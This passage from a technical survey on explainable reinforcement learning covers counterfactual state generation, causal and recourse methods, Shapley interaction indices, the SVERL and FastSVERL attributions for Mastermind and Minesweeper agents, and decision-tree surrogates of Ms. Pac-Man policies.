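A state was plausible if no station held, lent or was short of more bikes than its capacity. GANterfactual-RL generated states that broke this rule in 18% of cases because it doesn't account for how features depend on each other.

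But 31% of 38 features is about 12, and the faster variants changed about 22. Even a short wait can alter the weather, the demand and the stock at several stations. A reader shown such a state learns that the agent would act differently there, but has to guess which change was responsible. Gajcin and colleagues did not test the explanations on people.

### Generated pictures

When the state is a screen, changing one feature means redrawing part of the picture. Saulières reviews 54 works on explaining actions, of which only five use counterfactual states, and the best-known ones generate images. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) trained a network to redraw Atari screens so that the agent would choose another action.

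An encoder compresses a screen s into 16 numbers, E(s), and a second network is trained to predict the agent's action probabilities from them. The encoder is trained to prevent this, so E(s) keeps the general scene but loses whatever determined the action. A generator learns to reconstruct the screen from E(s) and the action probabilities together, so it learns how the screen varies with those probabilities.

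To explain why the agent didn't take action a′, the program works with the agent's internal representation of the screen, compressed by another network into a point z₀. It looks for a nearby point z that makes a′ more probable:

$$z^{*}=\arg\min_{z}\ \lVert z-z_0\rVert^2+\log\bigl(1-\pi(z,a')\bigr).$$

The second term falls as the probability of a′ rises. The generator draws the new screen from the original E(s) and the action probabilities at z*. Distance is therefore measured inside the agent's network, so the nearest counterfactual isn't necessarily the one with the fewest changed pixels.

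This procedure does not apply the rules of the game. One generated Seaquest screen contained two submarines, although no screen in the training data did. Saulières reproduces a Ms. Pac-Man screen on which the agent supposedly moves left, but Ms. Pac-Man is missing from it. Thirty people rated Space Invaders screens on a scale from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real), giving generated screens an average of 4.00 and real ones 4.97.

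The imperfect pictures still helped people diagnose a faulty agent. Olson and colleagues trained a Space Invaders agent that couldn't see its own ship but scored about as well as a normal agent. From videos alone, 17 of 30 people (57%) picked out the faulty agent and none identified its fault. With generated pictures, 27 (90%) picked it out and 60% identified the fault. In these pictures, the faulty agent's ship never moved, because the agent's choice of action didn't depend on the ship's position.

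Another 30 people saw real frames from a store of 25 million. Each was the frame closest to the current one, as represented in the agent's network, among those that led to a different action. The participants' success fell from 63% to 47%, a drop that could be due to chance. The closest real frame often differed greatly from the current one, for example by showing many more aliens or a game that had just restarted. A state that really occurred is of little use if too many features differ at once. The bike-sharing explanations may have the same problem.

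Olson and colleagues used a stronger setting for the faulty agent's generator to make its changes easier to see, so the pictures of the two agents may have differed for reasons other than the fault. They also didn't report how often the agent takes the new action when it receives the generated screen. They consider this measure misleading because a network can respond strongly to obviously fake pictures.

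*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that generates pictures of what the world should have looked like for the agent to choose the action the user wanted. One network learns to predict how the agent's actions change its surroundings, and a second learns to infer the earlier state from the later one. The first network predicts where the user's preferred action would have led, and the second uses that prediction to reconstruct a state in which the agent would have taken that action.

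In their study, an agent failed to make coffee in a virtual kitchen because somebody had moved, blocked or removed an object. Participants had to identify the object and what had happened to it. The 37 who saw the generated pictures were right 65% of the time on average, compared with 27% for the 33 who didn't. But each agent had trained in a kitchen that never changed, so the pictures largely showed the original layout, and participants could find the answer by spotting the difference. Those who saw the pictures did worst when the missing object was not needed for the recipe (27%, against 3% without the pictures). This case is closest to a false cue, because an unnecessary object had apparently become important to the policy.

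### Causes that people supply

One can also work out a new state from its causes instead of generating it directly. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) have a person draw a graph of which variables affect which others, with an action attached to each arrow. In a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, building supply depots affects the number of depots, which affects the size of the army, which affects how many enemy units and buildings the army destroys. The program learns the strength of each effect from the agent's stored experience.

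To explain why the agent built a depot instead of barracks, the program follows the arrows from both actions to the goals and compares the values along the way. In the example, the agent has one depot, while the best conditions for building barracks include three. The resulting explanation is that having more depots is more desirable, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

This explains why the action is useful, but the policy may have chosen it for another reason. An agent that builds a depot whenever an irrelevant number appears on the screen would get the same explanation, because the graph describes the game. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a later extension, adds a decision tree to represent the policy itself.

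Madumal and colleagues tested their causal explanations on 120 people who watched agents play StarCraft II. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, reports that these explanations helped people predict the agent's next action significantly better than the alternatives did. People were also more satisfied with them, but did not trust the agent significantly more.

Karimi and colleagues use causal relationships between features in algorithmic recourse, which is advice on how to get a better decision. In their example, a bank grants a loan if salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 is $25,000 short. The usual search finds that raising the salary by $25,000 or the savings by $5,000 would be enough. But if people save 30% of their salary, every extra dollar of salary adds 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 dollars to the total.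 A raise of $10,000 is then enough, because it also increases savings by $3,000.

Advice based on counterfactuals can also fail when features are dependent. A rice farmer who follows such advice and moves to higher ground also gets lower temperatures, so the harvest may not improve. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing only the features named in a counterfactual is guaranteed to produce it if and only if those features affect no others. They therefore search for the set of interventions that takes the least effort and calculate all the consequences, which requires knowing the complete causal equations and assuming there are no hidden common causes.

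RACCER handles the same problem without equations. When it tries an action in the simulator, the simulator produces all the consequences. The methods differ mainly in where this knowledge of the environment comes from:

| Method | Knowledge of the environment | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Elashkin and Grumberg | A list of features and their possible values | Its actions |
| Mahalanobis distance | Correlations in the visited states | Its actions |
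| Olson and colleagues | Millions of recorded screens | The inside of its network |
| Gajcin and Dusparic | A simulator that can start from any state | Its actions and estimated returns |
| Madumal and colleagues | A causal graph drawn by hand, and recorded experience | Its actions |
| Karimi and colleagues | All causal equations | Its decisions |

A simulator that can start from any state is not always available. Gajcin and colleagues had to add this function to the bike-sharing simulation, and a real city cannot be reset to an earlier state.

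### Other doses and other strategies

Several recent methods alter the agent's actions instead of the state. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, deal with actions that can take any value, such as a dose of insulin. Starting from a recorded sequence of actions a₀, …, aₙ, they look for a similar sequence a′₀, …, a′ₙ with a higher return. The distance between the two is

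$$D=\sum_{i=0}^{n}\frac{|a_i-a'_i|}{|a_i|+\delta},$$

where δ is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. They train a new policy that receives the usual reward minus this distance at the end of each sequence.

In one example, an hour of treatment for a simulated diabetes patient had a return of 12.8, and a slightly different series of doses (at a distance of 1.13) would have raised the return to 13.7. Users can also require certain actions, such as a prescribed dose whenever blood sugar is below 100 mg/dL. In a LunarLander test with only 12 recorded sequences, the method found a better alternative for 81% of them, compared with 61% when the researchers just reran the original policy.

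The distance exaggerates changes to doses near zero. If δ is 0.001, doubling a dose from 0.03 to 0.06 adds about 1 to the distance, but giving 0.03 where the agent gave nothing adds 30. The method would therefore tend not to suggest an injection that the agent had skipped. It also explains how the patient could have done better, rather than which features led the agent to its dose.

*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lets users ask for alternatives in words. Its agent controls two pumps that fill four connected water tanks. If a user asks what a more cautious controller would do, a language model chooses a factor α between 0 and 1, and each new pump setting moves only that fraction of the way from the previous setting to the agent's original choice. Users can also ask for a completely different strategy, such as switching a pump on and off at fixed levels, and the language model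 writes the code for it. A simulator then calculates what would have happened to the water levels.

Other researchers look for the smallest change to a whole policy. *BXRL* (2026) describes a method that moves a policy towards a target return while keeping its action probabilities close to the original ones. Under the new policy, a car that collides too often might slow down more when another vehicle is close ahead and otherwise drive as before. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) cites similar work by Kobialka and colleagues, who compute the smallest changes to a strategy that would make it likely to reach a desired state.

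### When an unreachable state is the better test

For the car that always follows a driver who stops at red lights, RACCER would explain a stop by showing a state with a green light and a moving car ahead. It would show the same state whether the policy responds to the light or to the other car.

The more strongly two features are correlated, the larger the Mahalanobis distance to states that would separate them. For two standardised features with correlation ρ, changing one by 1 while holding the other fixed gives a distance of 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 2.29 at a correlation of 0.9 and 7.09 at 0.99. At a correlation of 1, the covariance matrix Σ has no inverse, so the distance is undefined.

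Elashkin and Grumberg include states that the agent can't reach, because they want to know how the policy would respond outside its usual experience. They also collect the region of states that are connected to the present one by single changes and lead to the same action. When their half-trained taxi wrongly drove north, this region contained only the present state, so any single change altered the action. The fully trained taxi correctly drove south, and the region grew to 125 states. For the pick-up, a region of only three states was a good sign, since the taxi should pick up its passenger nowhere else. A reader therefore needs to know the task to tell whether a small region means that the policy is fragile or that the action is right in only a few states.

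Unreachable states can also reveal that a policy relies on a false cue. ReCCoVER exposed the taxi policy's confusion by changing the destination during the trip. RACCER could never make this change because none of the taxi's actions changes the destination.

*Counterfactual Training* (2026) distinguishes plausible counterfactuals, which fit the data, from faithful ones, which fit what the model has learned. If a policy has learned a false cue, its faithful counterfactuals may well be implausible, and accepting only plausible ones would hide the fault. The paper proposes training models so that their faithful counterfactuals are also plausible, but this doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing policy.

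As in the dispute over attributions, one can object that a network's output may be meaningless for unfamiliar inputs. The objection is strong for a screen with two submarines but much weaker for a red light with no car ahead, because a test engineer can arrange that situation by asking the other driver to turn off before the light.

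## Mastermind and Minesweeper: features that matter in combination

Three imaginary agents each have to go left or right. The first must reach the goal that has the same colour as a signal, and the two goals swap sides at random, so its features are the colour of the signal and the colour of the goal on the left. The second gets the same instruction from a lamp and a loudspeaker, which always agree. The third gets hints from two people who guess independently of each other. It follows them if they agree and tosses a coin if they don't. All three agents are about to go left, and the table gives the probability that they would do so if they knew only some of their features:

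| Agent's features | Neither known | First known | Second known | Both known | Shapley values | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal and left-hand goal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 and 0.25 | +0.5 |
| Lamp and loudspeaker | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 and 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Two independent hints | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0 |

The Shapley values are the same for all three agents. But if one feature became unavailable, the first agent could only guess, the second would act as before, and the third would still go left three times out of four.

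The last column does distinguish them. For features 1 and 2, it contains

$$v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})+v(\emptyset)=\bigl[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\bigr]-\bigl[v(\{1\})-v(\emptyset)\bigr].$$

The first bracket on the right is what feature 1 adds when the agent already has feature 2, and the second bracket is what it adds on its own. The Shapley value is the average of these two numbers, and the interaction is their difference. A positive interaction means the agent needs the features together, and a negative one means each makes the other less necessary.

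### Changing one feature at a time

Suppose a car brakes if the light is red or a pedestrian is on the crossing, and both are true now. If an engineer turns the light green or removes the pedestrian, but not both, the car still brakes because the other reason remains. Someone who changes only one feature at a time would conclude that the car responds to neither.

Many of the methods described so far have this weakness. Greydanus and colleagues' heatmaps blur one patch of the screen at a time, so two patches that carry the same information can both look unimportant. ReCCoVER also forces only one feature at a time to a new value. A counterfactual search that allows two changes at once can find features that matter in combination, but methods that prefer few changes try such pairs last.

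When an agent needs both features, adding up their separate effects overstates their joint effect instead. Hiding either feature from the agent with the coloured signal lowers the probability of going left by 0.5. These effects add up to 1, but the two features together raise the probability by only 0.5.

### Scores for pairs and larger groups

With more than two features, the interaction of a pair can depend on what else the agent knows. The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens introduced, therefore averages it over all sets T of other features. For any group of features S, it is

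$$I_S(v)=\sum_{T\subseteq F\setminus S}\frac{|T|!\,(|F|-|S|-|T|)!}{(|F|-|S|+1)!}\,\Delta_S v(T),\qquad \Delta_S v(T)=\sum_{L\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|L|}\,v(T\cup L).$$

If S is a pair, Δ is the same four-term expression as before, with T added to every set. If S is a single feature, the index is the ordinary Shapley value.

This index gives up efficiency, because the single-feature scores already add up to the whole gain and leave nothing for the pairs. For the agent with the coloured signal, the two single-feature scores of 0.25 and the pair score of +0.5 add up to 1 instead of 0.5. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) explains that Shapley's axioms can be extended to groups, but many indices then satisfy them, so a unique index requires another condition.

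*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) keeps efficiency and lets the user choose the largest group size. If that size is two, each single feature receives only what it adds when nothing else is known, and the pairs share the rest. A pair's share is its interaction given the features that come before both of its members, averaged over all orderings of the features (*Technical Note*, 2020).

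Faith-Shap, the index of Tsai and colleagues, builds on another property of Shapley values. They approximate v by addition more closely than any other choice of one number per feature, if the sets of features are suitably weighted and the match must be exact for the empty and full sets. For all three agents above, this approximation gives a probability of 0.75 when one feature is known, which is correct only for the agent with independent hints. Faith-Shap also assigns a number to each pair, or to larger groups, and finds the best fit again.

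With only two features, both newer indices give 0, 0 and +0.5 for the coloured signal, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 for the lamp and loudspeaker, and 0.25, 0.25 and 0 for the hints. Each set adds up to 0.5, as efficiency requires.

With more features, the indices weight the sets T differently. The Shapley interaction index gives every size of T the same total weight. Shapley-Taylor gives more weight to small sets, where the agent knows little else, and Faith-Shap gives most weight to sets of medium size. Tsai and colleagues show how much this matters with a task for 11 people. One person alone achieves nothing. A group of two or more achieves 1 per person, minus p for every pair in the group, because people may fail to cooperate. The scores are:

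| Index | One person, p = 0.1 | Pair, p = 0.1 | One person, p = 0.2 | Pair, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | +0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.09 | 0.95 | −0.19 |

Tsai and colleagues argue that the scores should be close to 1 for a person and −p for a pair, which only Faith-Shap gives. The example suits their index, though, because the rule against working alone affects only the smallest groups. A score of 0 is also correct as a description of what a person can achieve alone. For a policy, the choice of index depends on whether one wants to know how two features work together when the agent knows almost nothing else or when it knows about half of the state.

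Most uses of these indices concern predictive models. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) names protein interactions and drug combinations as areas where joint effects are central. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) applies a version of Shapley-Taylor to language models. It computes the interaction for all the model's outputs and combines the results into one number with a norm, which measures the size of a list of numbers. A norm is never negative, so interactions of +0.5 and −0.5 would look the same, and we could no longer distinguish inputs that the model needs together from inputs that duplicate each other.

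Any of the three indices can be computed for a policy by setting v to the probability of an action. Beechey and colleagues don't compute them, and it is unclear whether anyone has done so for a reinforcement-learning policy. One practical obstacle is the number of scores, since 16 features form 120 pairs. An alternative is to give the agent the important combinations as features, such as the distance between ball and paddle in Pong, but this requires knowing in advance which combinations matter.

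### A negative score can come from the data

The lamp and the loudspeaker have an interaction of −0.5 even if the agent never listens to the loudspeaker, because with conditional filling-in the sound reveals what the lamp shows. A car that brakes for a red light or a pedestrian can have the same score because either one is enough to make it brake. The score combines feature dependence with feature interaction. These two effects can also cancel, as in König and colleagues' second case, where the pair would score zero.

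Marginal filling-in removes the effect of dependence. At the road sign with a right arrow and 10 miles, it gives an interaction of 0 for a car that uses only the arrow, +0.5 for one that turns right only if both readings indicate a right turn, and −0.5 for one that turns right if at least one reading does. The last two cars had identical marginal credits, but the interaction distinguishes them. As before, the calculation needs the policy's outputs at signs that the car never encounters.

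### The clues in Mastermind

Beechey and colleagues applied SVERL to a small version of Mastermind. The agent has to find a hidden code of two letters, each A or B, in at most three guesses, and receives −1 for every wrong guess. After each guess, a position clue gives the number of correct letters in the right place, and a misplaced clue gives the number of correct letters in the wrong place. The state is the board with all guesses and clues so far. (The paper counts 16 features, although three guesses with two letters and two clues each would make 12.)

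In the game they explain, the code is AB, and the agent guesses AA, then BA, then AB:

| Guess | Credit for the action | Credit for the return | Credit for the predicted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | Positive for the empty bottom row | None | Negative for the empty bottom row |
| BA | Positive for the position clue | Positive for the position clue | Negative for the position clue |
| AB | High for the previous guess and its clues | High for the same features | High for the same features |

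Every first guess is equally good, so no feature receives credit for the return at the start. The predicted return is −1 on the empty board, compared with an average of −0.625 over all the boards from which the agent makes a guess, so the empty row receives negative credit for the prediction. After the first guess, a position clue of 1 leaves two possible codes and an expected return of −0.5. A clue of 0 would have left only BB, which the agent would have guessed correctly. The clue of 1 is therefore useful to the agent, even though it means a lower expected return than a clue of 0.

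The credits for the second guess can be worked out by hand. The agent makes half of its decisions on the empty board, a quarter after AA with a position clue of 1, an eighth after AA with a clue of 0, and an eighth after a second wrong guess. It chooses BA only in the second of these situations, so the probability of BA is ¼ if no features are known. Knowing only that the first position clue is 1 raises the probability to ⅔, since the board after the second wrong guess contains the same clue. Knowing only that the second row is empty gives 2/7. Knowing both gives 1. The interaction is

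$$1-\tfrac23-\tfrac27+\tfrac14\approx+0.30,$$

so the clue and the empty row work together: one narrows down the code and the other shows that the agent has not yet tried BA.

Other features on the same board duplicate one another. The four entries in the second row are always all empty or all filled, so any one of them is enough to tell whether the row is empty. With conditional filling-in, the position clue has a Shapley value of about 0.38, each of the other three entries in the first guess about 0.08, and each empty entry in the second row about 0.03.

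A human player would consider the clue and the letters AA together, because "one letter is in the right place" means nothing unless one knows the guess. The attribution still gives the letters little credit. This agent always opens with AA, so the clue already implies the letters in the states it visits. If the agent varied its first guess, the clue alone would no longer be enough. The attribution therefore misses part of the game's logic because of a dependence that the policy created.

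### The square that locates the second mine

In Minesweeper, the player opens squares on a grid while avoiding hidden mines. An opened square shows how many of its neighbours contain a mine. Beechey and colleagues used a 4 × 4 grid with two mines. The 16 features are the squares, each either unopened or showing 0, 1 or 2. There are about 175,000 states. The agent receives −1 if it hits a mine and 0 otherwise.

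They explain two successive moves, in which the agent opens square (4, 2) and then (4, 4). In both states, (4, 2) receives the most credit for the action and for the return. Several squares help to locate the first mine, but only the number on (4, 2) determines where the second mine is.

This reason fits the second move but not the first, when (4, 2) was still closed and showed no number. The square probably gets credit at the first move because the agent can only open closed squares, so knowing that (4, 2) is closed makes opening it more likely. Beechey and colleagues found that closed squares contribute positively to the probability that the agent opens them.

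The low credit for the other squares can also be misleading. If five squares each reveal the position of the first mine, they share the credit for that information, and each receives a fifth. Their individual credits could then suggest that the first mine hardly matters, even though the agent needs to know where both mines are. The square (4, 2) stands out partly because no other square could replace it. A negative interaction between the squares around the first mine would show that they can replace one another.

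In the second state, closed squares with mines received negative credit for the return. Beechey and colleagues suspected that knowing such a square is closed makes the agent more likely to open it. To test this, they computed each square's contribution to the probability of opening that same square. The contribution was positive for closed squares, which supports their explanation. The original credits alone would not have shown this, because knowing that a square is closed could have lowered the return by making some other move more likely.

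For the predicted return, opened squares received positive credit and closed squares received negative credit. More closed squares usually mean more uncertainty about the mines and so a lower expected return, whether or not the agent uses a particular square for its next move.

### A threat of two marks in noughts and crosses

In the Tic-Tac-Toe position described earlier, the opponent's two marks receive the most credit for the return and none for the predicted return. The marks are a threat only because they are in the same line, but crediting each square separately doesn't show that the two matter as a pair.

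A score for pairs could reveal this if v is the return that the agent earns with partial information. It would not help if v is the prediction, because the prediction is zero for every set of features, and so are all the differences in the interaction formulas. Choosing the right thing to explain therefore comes before choosing a measure of interaction.

### A convincing explanation of swapped numbers

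Combinations also make attributions easy to misread. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (SVERL) reported that, for an agent in the taxi game, the taxi's x coordinate contributed much less to the return than its y coordinate. The paper's explanation was that an agent that observes only x might try to pick up the passenger in the wrong square and lose 10 points, and also observing y prevents this mistake.

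In 2025, Beechey and colleagues said that they had accidentally swapped the two values. The x coordinate actually contributes more to the return. They say their earlier reasoning was not entirely wrong but considered only some of the feature combinations.

The reasoning covers what y adds when x is already known, but a Shapley value gives equal weight to the orders in which y comes first, and those orders can favour x. With four features, each credit is an average over eight sets of other features, so a reader can usually find one set that makes a given number look sensible. The explanation seemed convincing even though it accounted for a difference in the wrong direction. A better check is to list what the feature adds to each set, or at least to predict the result before looking at it.

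In the same taxi example, a feature can do harm when another is missing. While the passenger is still waiting, the destination receives a small negative credit for the action. Beechey and colleagues suggest that a taxi given the destination but not the passenger's location may drive there too early. Once the passenger is on board, both features receive similar, high credit.

### The cost of considering every combination

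Exact Shapley values require v for every subset of features, and n features have 2ⁿ subsets. Conditional filling-in averages over states for each subset, so the computation for one explanation grows with 2ⁿ times the number of states. The small Minesweeper game has 65,536 subsets and 175,000 states, which gives a product of about 11 billion. Beechey and colleagues describe this as near the limit of feasibility.

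Explaining the return takes even more computation. Each subset changes how the agent acts in the explained state, so one has to recompute the expected return for every combination of state and subset.

Hiding only a few features at a time can miss features that become important only when many others are hidden. According to Beechey and colleagues, Wäldchen and colleagues (2022) hid only a few at a time when they trained agents to play Connect Four, because hiding too much made the training unstable.

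On the empty Mastermind board, any one of the four entries in the bottom row is enough to show that the game has just begun. Hiding at most three features always leaves at least one of these entries visible, so the agent still guesses AA and all four entries receive zero credit. Hiding all four is necessary to see that the agent needs this information.

The restriction also removes most of the calculation, measured by weight. The Shapley formula covers every set of known features that a given feature could join, and it gives each set size the same total weight. With 16 features and at most three hidden, only the sets of 13, 14 and 15 known features remain, and together they have 3/16 of the weight. The result is no longer a Shapley value and is not guaranteed to satisfy the axioms.

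### How FastSVERL learns an approximation

*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) introduces FastSVERL, which trains neural networks to estimate Shapley values instead of computing them one by one.

The first network learns the characteristic function. During training, it receives a visited state in which a random set of features has been replaced by a value that never occurs, and it has to predict the original policy's probability for an action. The error is

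$$\mathcal L(\beta)=\mathbb E\,\bigl|\pi(s,a)-\hat\pi(s,a\mid C;\beta)\bigr|^2,$$

where C is the set of visible features, $\hat\pi$ is the network's estimate and β stands for its weights. Several states may look the same once features are hidden, so the network can't always be right. The smallest error comes from predicting the average over these states, which is the value that conditional filling-in requires. Unlike the policy itself, this network learns during training what the placeholder value means.

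A second network learns the credits. For a state and an action, it produces one number φ̂ᵢ for each feature, and training minimises

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb E\,\Bigl|v(C)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in C}\hat\phi_i\Bigr|^2.$$

This is the same additive fit that Faith-Shap extends to pairs. The program samples sets of every size, with probabilities that match the weights in the Shapley formula. It then divides any remaining difference equally among the features so that the credits satisfy efficiency. After training, the network produces the credits for a new state in a single step.

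To explain the agent's return, FastSVERL also trains a network to predict what that return would be if the agent knew only some of the features. The network takes the state being explained and the set of known features as inputs, so one network handles every combination of known features.

### Accuracy, scale and what remains unchecked

Beechey and Şimşek compared the estimates with exact values in a Mastermind game with 8 features and 53 states. The average squared error fell below 0.01 for the networks needed to explain the return, though errors in one network made the next one less accurate. A squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, which is larger than most of the individual credits in the hand-worked Mastermind example. The largest game they checked against exact values had 15 features and over 100,000 states, and for that game they could check only the explanations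 of actions and predictions.

In a grid with an adjustable number of dimensions, the training needed to reach a fixed error grew with the number of states. Adding features while keeping the number of states the same made little difference. In three larger versions of Mastermind, the networks for explaining actions settled at a stable error after similar amounts of training:

| Features | States, at least | Updates, first network | Updates, second network |
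|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 43 million | 1.10 million | 0.73 million |
| 30 | 3.5 billion | 1.29 million | 0.78 million |
| 36 | 280 billion | 1.18 million | 0.71 million |

An exact calculation for the largest game would involve about 2 × 10²² terms. Beechey and Şimşek stress that a stable training error doesn't prove the credits are correct, because the second network is trained to explain the first network's estimates.

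The second network's error is also hard to interpret because it reflects both inaccurate estimates and the effects of features in combination. With three or more features, even a perfect network usually can't reduce the error to zero unless the features' contributions simply add up. For explanations of the return, the final error rose from 0.16 in the game with 24 features to 0.76 in the game with 36. This could mean that the estimates got worse, that combinations of features matter more in the larger game, or both.

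Beechey and Şimşek also tried leaving out the first network. Whenever the second network needed a value of v, they looked up one stored state that matched the known features and used the policy's output for that state. In the small Mastermind game, this halved the total training time and gave results as accurate as training with exact values. The method relies on matching states, which are hard to find when features are continuous measurements that rarely repeat.

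If the policy keeps changing, the explanations have to be updated with it. With only one or two updates of the explanation networks for each update of the agent, their error rose sharply while the agent was improving fastest. With ten or more, the error stayed fairly low. Training the networks on data from earlier policies was less accurate than using data from the current one, even after a correction for the difference between the policies. Beechey and Şimşek did not test whether the explanations help people.

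### A first guess that is not redundant

For the largest game, Beechey and Şimşek show the credits for one board. The code has four letters from A, B and C, and the agent has made these guesses:

| Guess | Letters | Right place | Wrong place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A A C A | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | C C C C | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | C B C C | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | B C C C | 2 | 2 |

The agent next guesses CCCB. Guesses 2 to 4 receive the most credit, and the first guess receives almost none. Beechey and Şimşek call the first guess redundant at this point, because the others show that the code consists of one B and three Cs.

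However, guesses 2 to 4 leave two possible codes, CCBC and CCCB. Only the clue from the first guess rules out CCBC, by showing that the third letter is C. The correct answer therefore depends on combining the first guess with the later ones.

The low credit may still be accurate. The agent chose its later guesses after receiving the first clue, so in the games it plays, it may be possible to infer the clue from those guesses. Alternatively, the approximation may have missed the combination, and the game is too large to compute exact values for comparison. One could instead change the clues for the first guess to 0 letters in the right place and 1 in the wrong place, and leave the rest of the board unchanged. This gives a legal board whose only possible code is CCBC. If the agent still guesses CCCB, it is ignoring the first clue.

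## Ms. Pac-Man explained through features a network learned

In Mastermind and Minesweeper, each feature was a letter, a clue or a square, so people knew what the credit was assigned to. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent receives only the screen. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) explains such agents through 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the image. Nobody chose these numbers for their meaning. A reader may therefore learn nothing about ghosts, pellets or walls from an explanation such as "feature 13 is above 0.81", even when it is correct about the network.

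### From a screen to a decision tree

The agent's input is a stack of four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, which a convolutional network compresses into 16. Qian and colleagues run a trained agent for 1,000 games and record the 16 numbers and the chosen action for every state it visits. They compute Shapley values for each recorded state, then fit three kinds of surrogate policy to the record: a decision tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression. A language model such as Gemini 2.5 Pro puts the surrogate's decisions into words.

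The Shapley values do not affect the surrogates, because the fitting step uses only the recorded numbers and actions.

They did shape the tree in the forerunner, which Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* and Qian and Zhao (2026) revised under the same title. It extends SILVER, a method by Li, Siddique and Cao for tasks with two actions. For each state s, the 16 Shapley values form a list Φ_s. The program sorts these lists into nine clusters, because Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions. For every pair of clusters i and j, it then picks the list whose distances from the two cluster centres, μ_i and μ_j, are most nearly equal:

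$$X_{ij}=\arg\min_{X\in\{\Phi_s\}}\Bigl|\,\lVert X-\mu_i\rVert^2-\lVert X-\mu_j\rVert^2\Bigr|.$$

Nine clusters form 36 pairs, so the program looks up the 36 states behind these lists, records the agent's action in each, and fits the tree to these examples. But a list can be equally far from two centres while being very far from both, so the agent's choice between actions isn't necessarily close in these states. ReShap trains on all visited states instead.

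### How well the surrogates play

Qian and colleagues let each surrogate play in place of the agent and compared the returns. They tested Ms. Pac-Man, RoadRunner (a game in which a bird flees from a coyote) and LunarLander. The table gives each surrogate's return as a percentage of the agent's:

| Task and agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | About 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
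| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | About 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | About 0% |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | About 0% |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1471.0% |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |

The A2C agents for the two Atari games are left out because they hardly played. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent chose action 8 in all 173,506 recorded states. A tree with a single leaf reproduces that agent with 100% fidelity, so even a perfect fidelity score can be uninformative.

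Linear regression does badly because it treats the actions' numbers as quantities, as did the earlier studies that averaged them. In the standard numbering for Ms. Pac-Man, action 6 moves up and left, 7 down and right, and 8 down and left. When 6 and 8 are equally plausible, a linear model outputs 7 and sends Ms. Pac-Man right, although both 6 and 8 would move her left. In one worked example, the model outputs 6.76, which ReShap rounds to 7. ReShap's forerunner always rounded down, which would have given 6, the opposite direction.

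Again, a model that matches the agent's actions more often does not always earn a higher return. For the DQN agent in LunarLander, the tree chose the same action as the agent in 78.0% of states and logistic regression in 73.0%, but logistic regression earned more than four times the tree's return. Qian and Zhao found the same in the earlier paper. Their logistic model of the PPO agent in Ms. Pac-Man had a fidelity of 82.9% but played poorly, while their tree for the DQN agent in RoadRunner had a fidelity of 54.7% and slightly outscored the agent.

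Qian and colleagues print each tree cut off after three levels, but they measured the fidelity and return in the table with the full tree. A tree grown on so many states with no size limit can have thousands of branches, too many for a person to read. So the experiments show that a decision tree can play Ms. Pac-Man from these 16 numbers about as well as the agent, but not that a three-level tree can.

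### What a cut-off tells the reader

In one state of the PPO agent, feature 13 is 6.81, above the printed tree's cut-off of 0.81. Feature 7 is 0.00, below its cut-off of 1.97, and feature 11 is 11.71, below its cut-off of 20.08. These comparisons lead to a leaf that assigns action 7. The agent chose that action in 75,899 (99.7%) of the 76,141 recorded states that end at this leaf.

This prediction is precise, but a player who reads it can't tell whether Ms. Pac-Man is chasing a pellet or running from a ghost. The language model was prompted to turn the numbers into a reason from the game, but it didn't have the information to do so. It answered that the agent chose action 7 "because feature F13 exceeded its root threshold" and the other two features were below theirs. It didn't mention that action 7 means down and right. The model was right not to invent a reason from the game, because it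 would have been guessing.

Language models can do better when the input has meaning. In *From Actions to Words*, Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) used a language model to summarise the goals and habits of agents in environments rich in meaning. In their user study, 75.5% of participants preferred these summaries to explanations that show examples of the agent's behaviour.

The index and scale of a learned feature are arbitrary. If an engineer multiplies feature 7 by ten and divides every weight applied to it by ten, the agent behaves exactly as before, but the cut-off in the tree rises from 1.97 to 19.7. The engineer could also swap features 7 and 8, along with their weights, without changing any action.

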